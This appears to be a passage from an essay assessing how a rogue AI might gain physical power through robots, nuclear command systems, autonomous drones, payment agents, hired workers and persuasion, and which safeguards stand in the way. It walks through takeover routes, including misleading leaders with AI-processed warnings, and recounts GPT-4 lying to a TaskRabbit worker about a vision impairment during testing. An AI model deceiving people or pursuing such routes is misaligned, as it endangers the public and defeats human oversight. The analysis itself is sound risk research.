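Most useful jobs have many steps, so a robot with a 96% success rate on each step can still fail often. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ends it, the robot's chance of finishing is 0.96^20, or about 44%.

Retries can greatly improve the robot's success rate. If it notices every mistake and can try each failed step once more, with the same 96% chance of success, both tries fail in only one step in 625, and it finishes about 97% of its jobs. But some mistakes don't allow a second try, because the glass has broken or the screw has rolled under a machine. The table below also shows how often a person would have to fix a remaining failure so that the robot could carry on.

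| After a mistake | Jobs finished without help | Calls for help per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot retry | 44% | 80 |
| It can retry half of its mistakes once | 66% | 42 |
| It can retry every mistake once | 97% | 3 |

The calculation optimistically assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A robot that failed because it misjudged where the shelf was will probably misjudge it again. In a simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it succeeded in two layouts, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

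To finish 99% of 20-step jobs with no retries or help, a robot could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps. Even on very simple work, a good robot can fall well short of that. DYNA Robotics ran one for 24 hours, and it folded more than 850 napkins with no human intervention, according to Rivière and Denain. Its success rate was 99.4%, or about one failure in 170 napkins. That is good enough for napkins, because a badly folded one does not spoil the next, but in a pump repair, a part fitted wrongly at the third step may ruin everything that follows.

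Most businesses do not need a robot that never fails, because they can send a person to help. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stores goods in warehouses, calls for a worker when it meets an item it can't handle. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices, but people had to teleoperate them in many unusual situations. A robot that needed help three times in 100 jobs would be a nuisance for a warehouse manager, but a rogue AI with no staff would lose a machine each time unless another robot could rescue it.

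Robots can also create more work for people than they save. In trials at Japanese care homes, staff ended up looking after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using the robots within days. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes this from an article by the journalist Samuel Greengard.

### Robots that already work for a living

Driverless cars are the best evidence that AI can control machines among the public for years at a time. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison, but there is far more evidence for its cars than for any humanoid robot.

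The cars still fail in situations that human drivers easily understand. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. City rides continued. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistakes, but in this case one regulator and one company could take them all off the freeway.

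Rivière and Denain found that robots that move around are much closer to routine use than robots that handle things. Reaching for a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of self-driving trucks to remote mines, where the trucks work continuously with little human oversight. Commercial underwater robots inspect pipes and cables. Robots also handle objects well where the owner can design the site around the robots, as in a warehouse. Rivière and Denain's review is from February 2026, before the recent jump in language model capabilities, but commercial use changes more slowly than test scores.

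The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots. Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

The industrial and humanoid counts don't separate out the robots that work without a teleoperator and choose their own movements. According to Rivière and Denain, the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a human operator. A typical one welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. It needs no teleoperator, but it can't do anything else until somebody reprograms it and probably fits a different tool. Many humanoids go to laboratories and demonstrations, so the number shipped is a poor measure of how many do useful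 work. Robots that could take on an unfamiliar job by themselves are certainly a tiny fraction of the millions installed.

### Brooks and the developers

Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2014 that a dangerous AI would need dexterous hands or other tools, still doubts that developers are close to building them. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human skill depends heavily on touch. A hand contains thousands of sensors that detect pressure, slipping and vibration. Most developers train their robots on video, which records none of this, so Brooks thinks training on more video would not help.

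The creator of a set of challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American that he had chosen tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using cameras alone. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision and simple grippers, and that developers could apparently make up for the missing sense with more training demonstrations.

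This is a good answer to the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch, but it does not show that robots do them well. Rivière and Denain note that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person and did not try an unfamiliar lock. They think the main obstacle to wider use is robots' difficulty with transfer, meaning handling new objects and places without much retraining. DeepMind described fine work with several fingers as still challenging when it released Gemini Robotics 2.

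Brooks also dismissed language models, telling Greengard that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." That now looks wrong, or at least too strong, because language models lead Playground's index. Their success may come from skills other than language, such as interpreting images and correcting their own code, but developers did not have to build a separate kind of AI to get those skills.

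His argument about time has held up better. Brooks (2017) objected to a forecast that robots would take almost all of a million American grounds maintenance jobs in 10 to 20 years. He wrote that no robots were doing those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations. He argued that people tend to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and gave GPS as an example. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 and first used them in war in 1991, but did not generally accept their value until the early 2000s. The satellites now also help to synchronise the electricity grid and provide locations to joggers' watches.

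Somebody has to manufacture robots, persuade customers that they are safe and arrange for repairs, and a better model speeds up these steps only a little. Developers can reply that software spreads faster than satellites, and that a new model can improve a robot already in a factory overnight. Cardenas's few weeks of extra training are an example. Even if Playground's faster forecast for test scores proves correct, robots might not do most physical work for many years. That delay would give people time to prepare, but it is less reassuring as a permanent defence, because a rogue AI could wait while businesses bought the robots for their own reasons.

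### Who controls a robot

A rogue AI would not have to own any of these machines if it could give them orders. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot or other device connected to the internet. It also points out that language models currently respond slowly, that internet connections add delay, and that remote direction may be less reliable than a robot's established software. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when a robot is moving boxes, but it could make a robot fall over when it needs to catch its balance.

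More people and companies can control a modern robot than its owner may realise. The manufacturer may be able to update its software, another company may supply the AI model, and a contractor's staff may take over when the robot gets stuck. Figure already uses OpenAI's models to help its robots track their progress through a task, and Elon Musk has described Grok, his own company's model, as a future coordinator for Tesla's humanoids. If a model in such a position went rogue, it would already have access to the robots, just as a rogue assistant in a grid control room would already have access to the grid's systems.

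Outsiders may also take control of robots. IEEE Spectrum reported in September 2025 that security researchers had found a flaw that could let an attacker take over several Unitree robot models, including the G1. The researchers were trying to get the flaw fixed. Their finding concerns one manufacturer's security and does not show that an AI has seized robots.

An intruder's options depend on the type of robot. A welding arm bolted to the floor could stop or damage a production line, but it could not walk to a substation and repair a circuit breaker. Vulcan can hardly move from its place. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. Self-driving cars and trucks can travel much further, but they cannot load themselves. A humanoid could in principle do many jobs, but there are few of them, and they need frequent charging.

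Developers are trying to stop robots from obeying harmful instructions. DeepMind has published a test of several hundred requests that look ordinary but would lead a robot to do something unsafe. Its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model, according to 凤凰网科技. This is useful protection against a person who tries to trick a robot, but much less so against a rogue AI controlling the robot, because the model that is supposed to refuse harmful instructions would be the one giving them.

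Owners therefore need controls that do not depend on the model, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power and a way to refuse or reverse software updates. Factories have long fitted machines with emergency stops to protect workers from malfunctions, and these would also stop a robot under hostile control. But someone has to be close enough to press the button, and some robots are bought to work where there are no people.

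## Access to weapons

Armed forces buy machines for places too dangerous to send people, and many of these machines carry explosives. Timothy B. Lee expected governments to notice anyone who built a private army, but an AI that gained command of an existing arsenal would not have to build one. How hard it would be to gain command depends on the weapon. A nuclear launch still requires several people to act, while some of the cheap drones in Ukraine steer themselves for the last part of an attack.

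### How a nuclear launch order works

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order weapons into use. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service outlines the process. If sensors detect a possible attack, military leaders brief the president in an emergency conference and explain the options. The president chooses a prepared plan or, if there is time, asks for a different one. The president then proves his identity with personal codes and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters whose nuclear forces carry it out.

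The process is designed for speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

The communications have to keep working during and after a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that they consist of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They include satellites hardened against attack and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. To judge whether an attack is under way, the military compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so one faulty sensor should not be enough to convince anyone. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear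 War?* that the weapons have had locks against unauthorised use since the 1960s.

There is no public case of an AI launching a nuclear weapon, or of a military giving an AI the power to launch one, even in a trial. Because militaries are secretive about nuclear weapons, this lack of public cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a civilian technology such as delivery robots. But the main obstacle is publicly known to be that a particular person has to order a launch and military crews have to carry it out.

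The equipment for nuclear communications is changing, however. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it from 2025 to 2034. According to Dumbacher, most of the upgrades to the nuclear arsenal replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add AI. Defense officials have also discussed connecting nuclear communications more closely with conventional ones and using commercial systems. Similar changes to electricity grids gave intruders more to attack. Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well the nuclear systems would withstand a cyberattack, but the results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this obstacle has weakened.

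### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that the statement echoed an earlier one by the United States, Britain and France. The Trump administration reaffirmed the US policy in May 2026, in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

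*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Washington-based Arms Control Association, also quotes similar statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. It has none from Israel or North Korea, the other two countries with nuclear weapons.

Under a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon does not wait for permission, so it can attack while that person is distracted.

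The American promise covers informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself, so an AI could prepare everything a president sees without breaking it. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The Arms Control Association found no agreed rules for putting the principle into practice, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about doing so.

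Governments find it relatively easy to disavow a nuclear launch by an AI acting alone, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Yet they have made no formal commitments to renounce such a launch. A binding agreement would be better, but even informal promises are useful against a rogue AI, because as long as governments keep them, there will be no automatic launch system for it to take over.

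### Misleading the people who can launch

An AI would not need the power to launch weapons itself if it could convince a president that an attack was coming. Dumbacher, who worked on the details of the 2024 commitment while in government, considers false information the main danger AI poses to nuclear systems. Such information could come from a flawed warning system or from faked videos that distort leaders' view of a crisis.

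Militaries have good reasons to use AI in their nuclear systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that analysts may be unable to process all the satellite and radar data quickly enough in a crisis. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real launches, or recognise that a sensor was faulty. Recognising faults could prevent a disaster, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, provided that people keep making the critical decisions.

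But Agahi points out that an AI that detects a launch may lack the political and military context an experienced officer would use to judge whether it was a threat. The officer may then trust the AI too much. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of this automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's analysis to one's own judgement. It also warns that commanders under pressure may consider only the options that software has generated. A president with less than ten minutes to decide has little time to ask how the software produced those options.

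SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) concludes that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning, but also adds vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental escalation. No public record shows how often an AI warning system would be wrong in a real crisis. There have been very few real attacks or near-attacks to train one on, and Dumbacher considers the shortage of good training data a notable problem.

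A false warning would not necessarily start a war. The president can wait, because American submarines could probably still retaliate after an attack. Some analysts also doubt that a president would take ambiguous signals as proof of an all-out attack. The Cold War partly supports them, since the United States received several false warnings and never launched. But people checked those warnings against other information, and such checks would be harder if one AI had already processed all the information.

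An AI could also cause a crisis without sending any warning. If it interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible, according to the US and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts want both governments to prepare for this together.

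It is unclear what a rogue AI would gain from a nuclear war. RAND found that even launching every warhead would probably leave survivors, and the war would destroy many of the power stations and data centres the AI needed. Threatening a nuclear war might be more useful to the AI than starting one, but a believable threat would require control of nuclear weapons, which no AI is known to have. An accidental nuclear war seems more likely than one an AI starts deliberately.

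The safeguards are much the same in either case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review of AI systems close to nuclear decisions, logs that investigators can check, and tests with the people who will use the systems. The riskiest uses should need approval at a higher level. Keeping at least one source of warning that no AI has processed would also help, because an officer could compare it with the AI-processed warnings.

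### Drones before and during the war in Ukraine

Conventional weapons have changed much more. In 2016 the best-known military drone was the American Reaper. Crews on the ground flew it by satellite link, chose its targets and fired its missiles. Some defensive weapons were more automatic. The Phalanx gun on warships was built to detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow, but it protected only the area around the ship.

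Researchers were already testing more independent drones. In October 2016, three US fighter jets released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over California, which flew in formation and made some decisions together.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made small drones a standard weapon. The most common kind is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using goggles that show the view from its camera. Most carry an explosive and fly into the target, so each is used once. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million of these drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. No army had anything comparable in 2016.

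The drones need a radio link to the pilot, and jamming often breaks it shortly before they reach the target. Developers therefore added software that can finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate is rough because nobody can run a controlled trial at the front, but even half that gain would give armies a strong reason to automate.

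The table sets out how software and people typically share the work on the more automated drones.

| Job | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Hold a course, or compare camera images with a map when satellite signals fail | Plan the mission and launch the drone |
| Target recognition | Pick out likely vehicles or soldiers in the video | Decide whether to attack them |
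| Final guidance | Follow a chosen target after the radio link breaks | Choose the target |
| Supply | Very little | Build, transport, charge and arm the drone |

Most drones in these figures had much less automation than this. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among Ukraine's purchases for 2024, less than 1% of the total. That share has probably grown since. But both armies also have a simpler way to avoid jamming, which is to fly drones that unwind a long fibre-optic cable behind them. The pilot stays in control throughout the flight, and nobody can take over the link by radio.

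By the five tests, gaining software control of conventional weapons has become less of an obstacle since 2016. The equipment exists in very large numbers, people operate it remotely, and AI has performed some of its functions in battle. However, soldiers gave the AI one narrow job at a time, which weakens the comparison with a takeover. There is no public evidence that an AI has planned a campaign, chosen its own targets and sent drones to attack them without any human approval.

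AI also helps to choose targets for weapons that people fire. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made the process much faster, according to Agahi. Such an AI could mislead a commander about a building, much as an AI in an early-warning centre could mislead a president about a missile. The commander might have more time than the president to check, but would have many more decisions to check.

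### The Pentagon's plans and rules

The US military wants many more drones and one organisation responsible for them. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under a single four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command begin operating by 1 October, according to a memo dated 30 November that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

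The new command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The command's approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry quickly build and sustain affordable drones in large numbers. Vincent's account of the memo describes no provision for letting software make decisions about targets.

Still, a single headquarters could make it more likely that the machines share software, and a flaw in shared software affects every machine that runs it. A single headquarters could also improve security, because one commander could insist on the same tests and shutdown method for all the machines. Which effect is larger will depend on decisions the Pentagon has yet to make or publish.

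American rules do not ban autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires them to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve some new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

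This allows a commander to send a weapon into an area to find targets of a certain type. The commander has exercised judgement, but may not know what the weapon will hit. The judgement also comes too early to stop an AI that changes the weapon's behaviour after launch. Requiring a person to approve each attack would be safer in this respect, but would make the weapon useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio link.

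### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries at a UN conference in Geneva decided on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The 128 members of the convention on conventional weapons have two years to draft it. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should identify which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which lawful weapons states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

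Most countries wanted a binding treaty on AI weapons, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The members can act only by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead, and left its legal status open. Campaigners called the result watered-down, which seems fair. A draft could still be useful if it gave governments a shared definition of human control, although Russia can also block that definition.

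The day before, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the broadcaster CNBC about an understanding between Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account.

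The meaning of the understanding is also uncertain. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" operations. A general who approves an operation is involved in it, even if software then picks every target. A strike by a drone that tracks a tank on its own for the last 300 metres of flight may not count as a major operation, so the understanding might not cover most of the automation in Ukraine.

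Such rules are meant mainly for war, but they also matter for takeover. When a weapon needs a person's approval to attack, that person can refuse. If armies remove this step to attack faster, a rogue AI that got into the weapon's controls would face one fewer obstacle. Governments can slow this change by agreement, but neither the Geneva decision nor the reported understanding yet obliges anyone to do so.

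### Fuel, ammunition and repairs

An AI that took control of a weapon's software would not necessarily gain lasting control of force, because armed machines need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only so much damage before these run out. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, therefore compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They worry more about military hacking software, which can copy itself and needs no ammunition.

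A single military machine depends on people to keep it running. A Reaper drone can stay in the air for about a day, but then it needs a runway, fuel and a ground crew. A tank without a mechanic will stop before long. This dependence may be a weaker obstacle when armies buy drones by the million, because a rogue AI might get control of a great many at once.

Even so, a large stock of drones can run out quickly. Ukraine planned to buy an average of about 12,000 first-person-view drones a day in 2025. An AI that somehow seized 100,000 of them and used them at that rate would run out in about eight days. Most would first have to be unpacked, charged, armed and carried within range, which people do by hand. To replace the drones, the AI would need the workers who assemble them and the suppliers who send motors and batteries.

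Eight days is long enough to do terrible damage, and might be long enough to frighten a government into surrender, as the bombing of Rotterdam frightened the Dutch in 1940. But drones that explode on impact cannot police a city or guard a power station afterwards. Larger armed robots might do some of this, but they would need recharging and repair every day among a hostile population.

The logistics argument is strong against an AI that has seized weapons openly, but much weaker against one that the military still trusts. Soldiers would keep charging batteries and loading explosives for a system they believed was working for their commanders, and factories would keep delivering. An army that relied on more drones and fewer soldiers would also have fewer people who could notice a strange order. Soldiers who did notice could stop supplying the machines, but they might be within range of the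 ones they had already armed.

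## Getting people to help

An AI system that cannot do physical work itself can ask, pay or persuade people to do it, as when soldiers charge and arm drones for a system they trust. The difficulty of getting such help therefore counts as a physical obstacle. People can already mend power lines, work at a laboratory bench and unload lorries, so most of the other obstacles would matter less if their help were easy to get.

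Timothy B. Lee thought an AI would struggle to get people's help, because a takeover would need thousands of helpers and a computer would have no special talent for recruiting them. Nobody can test the first claim without a takeover to study. The second is easier to check, because companies have since given AI agents ways to hire and pay people, and researchers have measured how well AI persuades people.

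### Whose money an agent spends

Software traded shares and reordered stock long before 2016, but it followed rules that people had written. A consumer agent can choose what to buy and navigate a shop website it has never seen. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

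A ChatGPT dot acts under its owner's name. It can now sign in to websites with the owner's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The owner has to approve the login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. With one password manager, the AI model never receives the password, but this doesn't limit what the dot does on the site.

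OpenAI controls payments more tightly. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November for some American subscribers, prompts the owner to check the items, total and card before every purchase, then approve it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network supplies a substitute card number, and the system records what the owner authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Shops' fraud filters can still block the agent's payments, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), and some retailers ban agents altogether.

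These controls will probably loosen. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Users can also fill MoonPay's PayBox with money or cryptocurrency for a Claude or ChatGPT agent to spend at shops that accept agents (Fortune, 2026). A rogue AI would have more use for computing than for consumer goods, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy extra computing for AI models within limits that the user sets.

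All these arrangements start with a person choosing to let an agent use their bank account or cryptocurrency. A rogue AI could misuse an account it had been given, or break into one, but the owner might notice the charges and the bank could freeze the card. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that banks have not settled how to treat fraud claims when an agent made the payment. Whoever bears the losses will have a good reason to watch what agents buy.

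Cryptocurrency needs no bank, but it was already available in 2016. The best-known case of an AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers gave it digital tokens that were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. People will evidently give money to an AI, if only because they find it funny, but in this case the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

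### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

The most famous case of an AI getting a stranger's help happened before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. When GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, it messaged a worker for help on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

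The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had told to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. OpenAI published the exchange in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023).

GPT-4 had more help than that account suggests. *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, goes through the testers' fuller description. A tester had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a person operated the website for GPT-4 because it could not browse the web. GPT-4 came up with the false excuse itself. The testers concluded that it was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

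Agents like Dots can operate a website themselves, so much of what the testers did in 2023 is no longer necessary. The case is still limited, though, because the worker did only one small job that looked harmless, after asking a single question.

### Websites where agents hire people

Software could hire people well before 2016. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let a program send small online tasks to workers and collect their answers. RentAHuman extended the idea to physical errands when it opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The customer, who may be a person or an AI agent, describes a task and the proof required. People apply, the customer picks one, and the site holds the payment until the customer accepts the proof.

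In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Its home page gave no number for completed jobs, which would be far more informative.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The site marked 37 of them as completed, but only two of those showed that a worker had been hired. Another 39 had been assigned to somebody and may have led to work later. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted his application or paid him.

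The site had grown by 31 May. That day, YeckehZaare (2026) gathered 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531. After he removed advertisements and other entries that weren't requests for work, 779 tasks remained. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the customer, and these came from 20 displayed names. Two rival sites were nearly empty. YeckehZaare studied the listings' requirements but did not observe whether anyone did the work or got paid.

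Nobody outside the company has published a reliable count of finished jobs, and the evidence suggests that few of the early listings led to finished work. The number of finished jobs for which an AI decided by itself to hire somebody must be even smaller. Of the 303 listings from February, 99 arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. One of these 99 listings offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and included the line "I need a body." It drew 31 applications. An AI may have written it unprompted, or the AI's owner may have arranged it as a joke.

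The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent approached him, so he applied for jobs. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The real purpose seems to have been publicity for the start-up. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer.

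The company's profile at Y Combinator, its investor, mentions more serious uses, including data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat that an AI manages. A laundromat would be better evidence than flowers, because somebody has to turn up every week. But the company wrote this description, which gives no results.

Willing workers do not seem hard to find. The typical listing in February had 29 applications, and the typical pay was $25. People also applied for some jobs that looked like fraud or impersonation, though applying does not show that they would have done the work. Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that the site was screening listings at all. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings, only one of them harmless, but the pair wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would do less well on new ones.

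### How well AI changes minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., Science, December 2025) reports one of the largest persuasion experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model for about nine minutes and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

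Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, though about 30% of the claims by the most persuasive version were inaccurate. In one part of the study, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained after a month.

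Effects were smaller when people had probably already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

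*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared AI with people who had a strong reason to win, which neither earlier experiment did. Some of its 1,242 participants took a quiz with money at stake while a partner in a text chat tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and human persuaders about 60% of the time, even though the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. Lee's claim that a computer has no special ability to persuade people now looks too strong, at least for short conversations in writing. These results don't address his other point, that people persuade better face to face.

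Persuasion by an AI can last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the AI was mostly giving people accurate evidence, which they could check afterwards. Someone who has to be deceived for months has many more chances to discover the lie.

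### From an errand to a harmful project

People risk nothing by changing a survey answer and little by changing a quiz answer, but they could lose their jobs or their freedom by helping a rogue AI. They would also have to keep helping when nobody was there to persuade them. No controlled experiment has tested whether AI can get people to help in this way, and an ethical one would be hard to design.

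In one of a few uncontrolled cases, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, which encouraged him when he told it of his plan. A British court sentenced him to nine years. But Chail was mentally ill and had brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case shows a chatbot strengthening an existing intention. It is poor evidence that an AI could persuade an ordinary electrician to adopt the AI's own goal.

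Many people have also become fond of particular models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Lee's remark that an AI "starts off with no friends" would be hard to defend for a model with millions of regular users. Still, these users were asking for the return of something they enjoyed, and they risked nothing by complaining online.

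An AI that fails to persuade one person can try another, and copies of it could try thousands at once, which a human recruiter can't do. But each person who refuses is also a possible witness, like the volunteer who turned down an agent's code during AISI's July exercise.

### Do helpers need to know?

Lee assumes that the thousands of helpers would have to join the plot. Holden Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes that some could help without realising it. Others might join because they were threatened, or because an AI truthfully promised to treat them better once it was in charge. He also argued that the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger if a person officially owned the land and the servers.

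The Manhattan Project gives this reply some historical support. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and most of them did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and adjusted knobs on machines that separated uranium, and many learned the purpose of the work only when they heard about Hiroshima.

However, the Manhattan Project had a government behind it. Officials could take land, censor newspapers, and tell curious workers that there was a war on. A rogue AI would have none of those powers at first. Even with those powers, officials did not stop several scientists from passing information to the Soviet Union.

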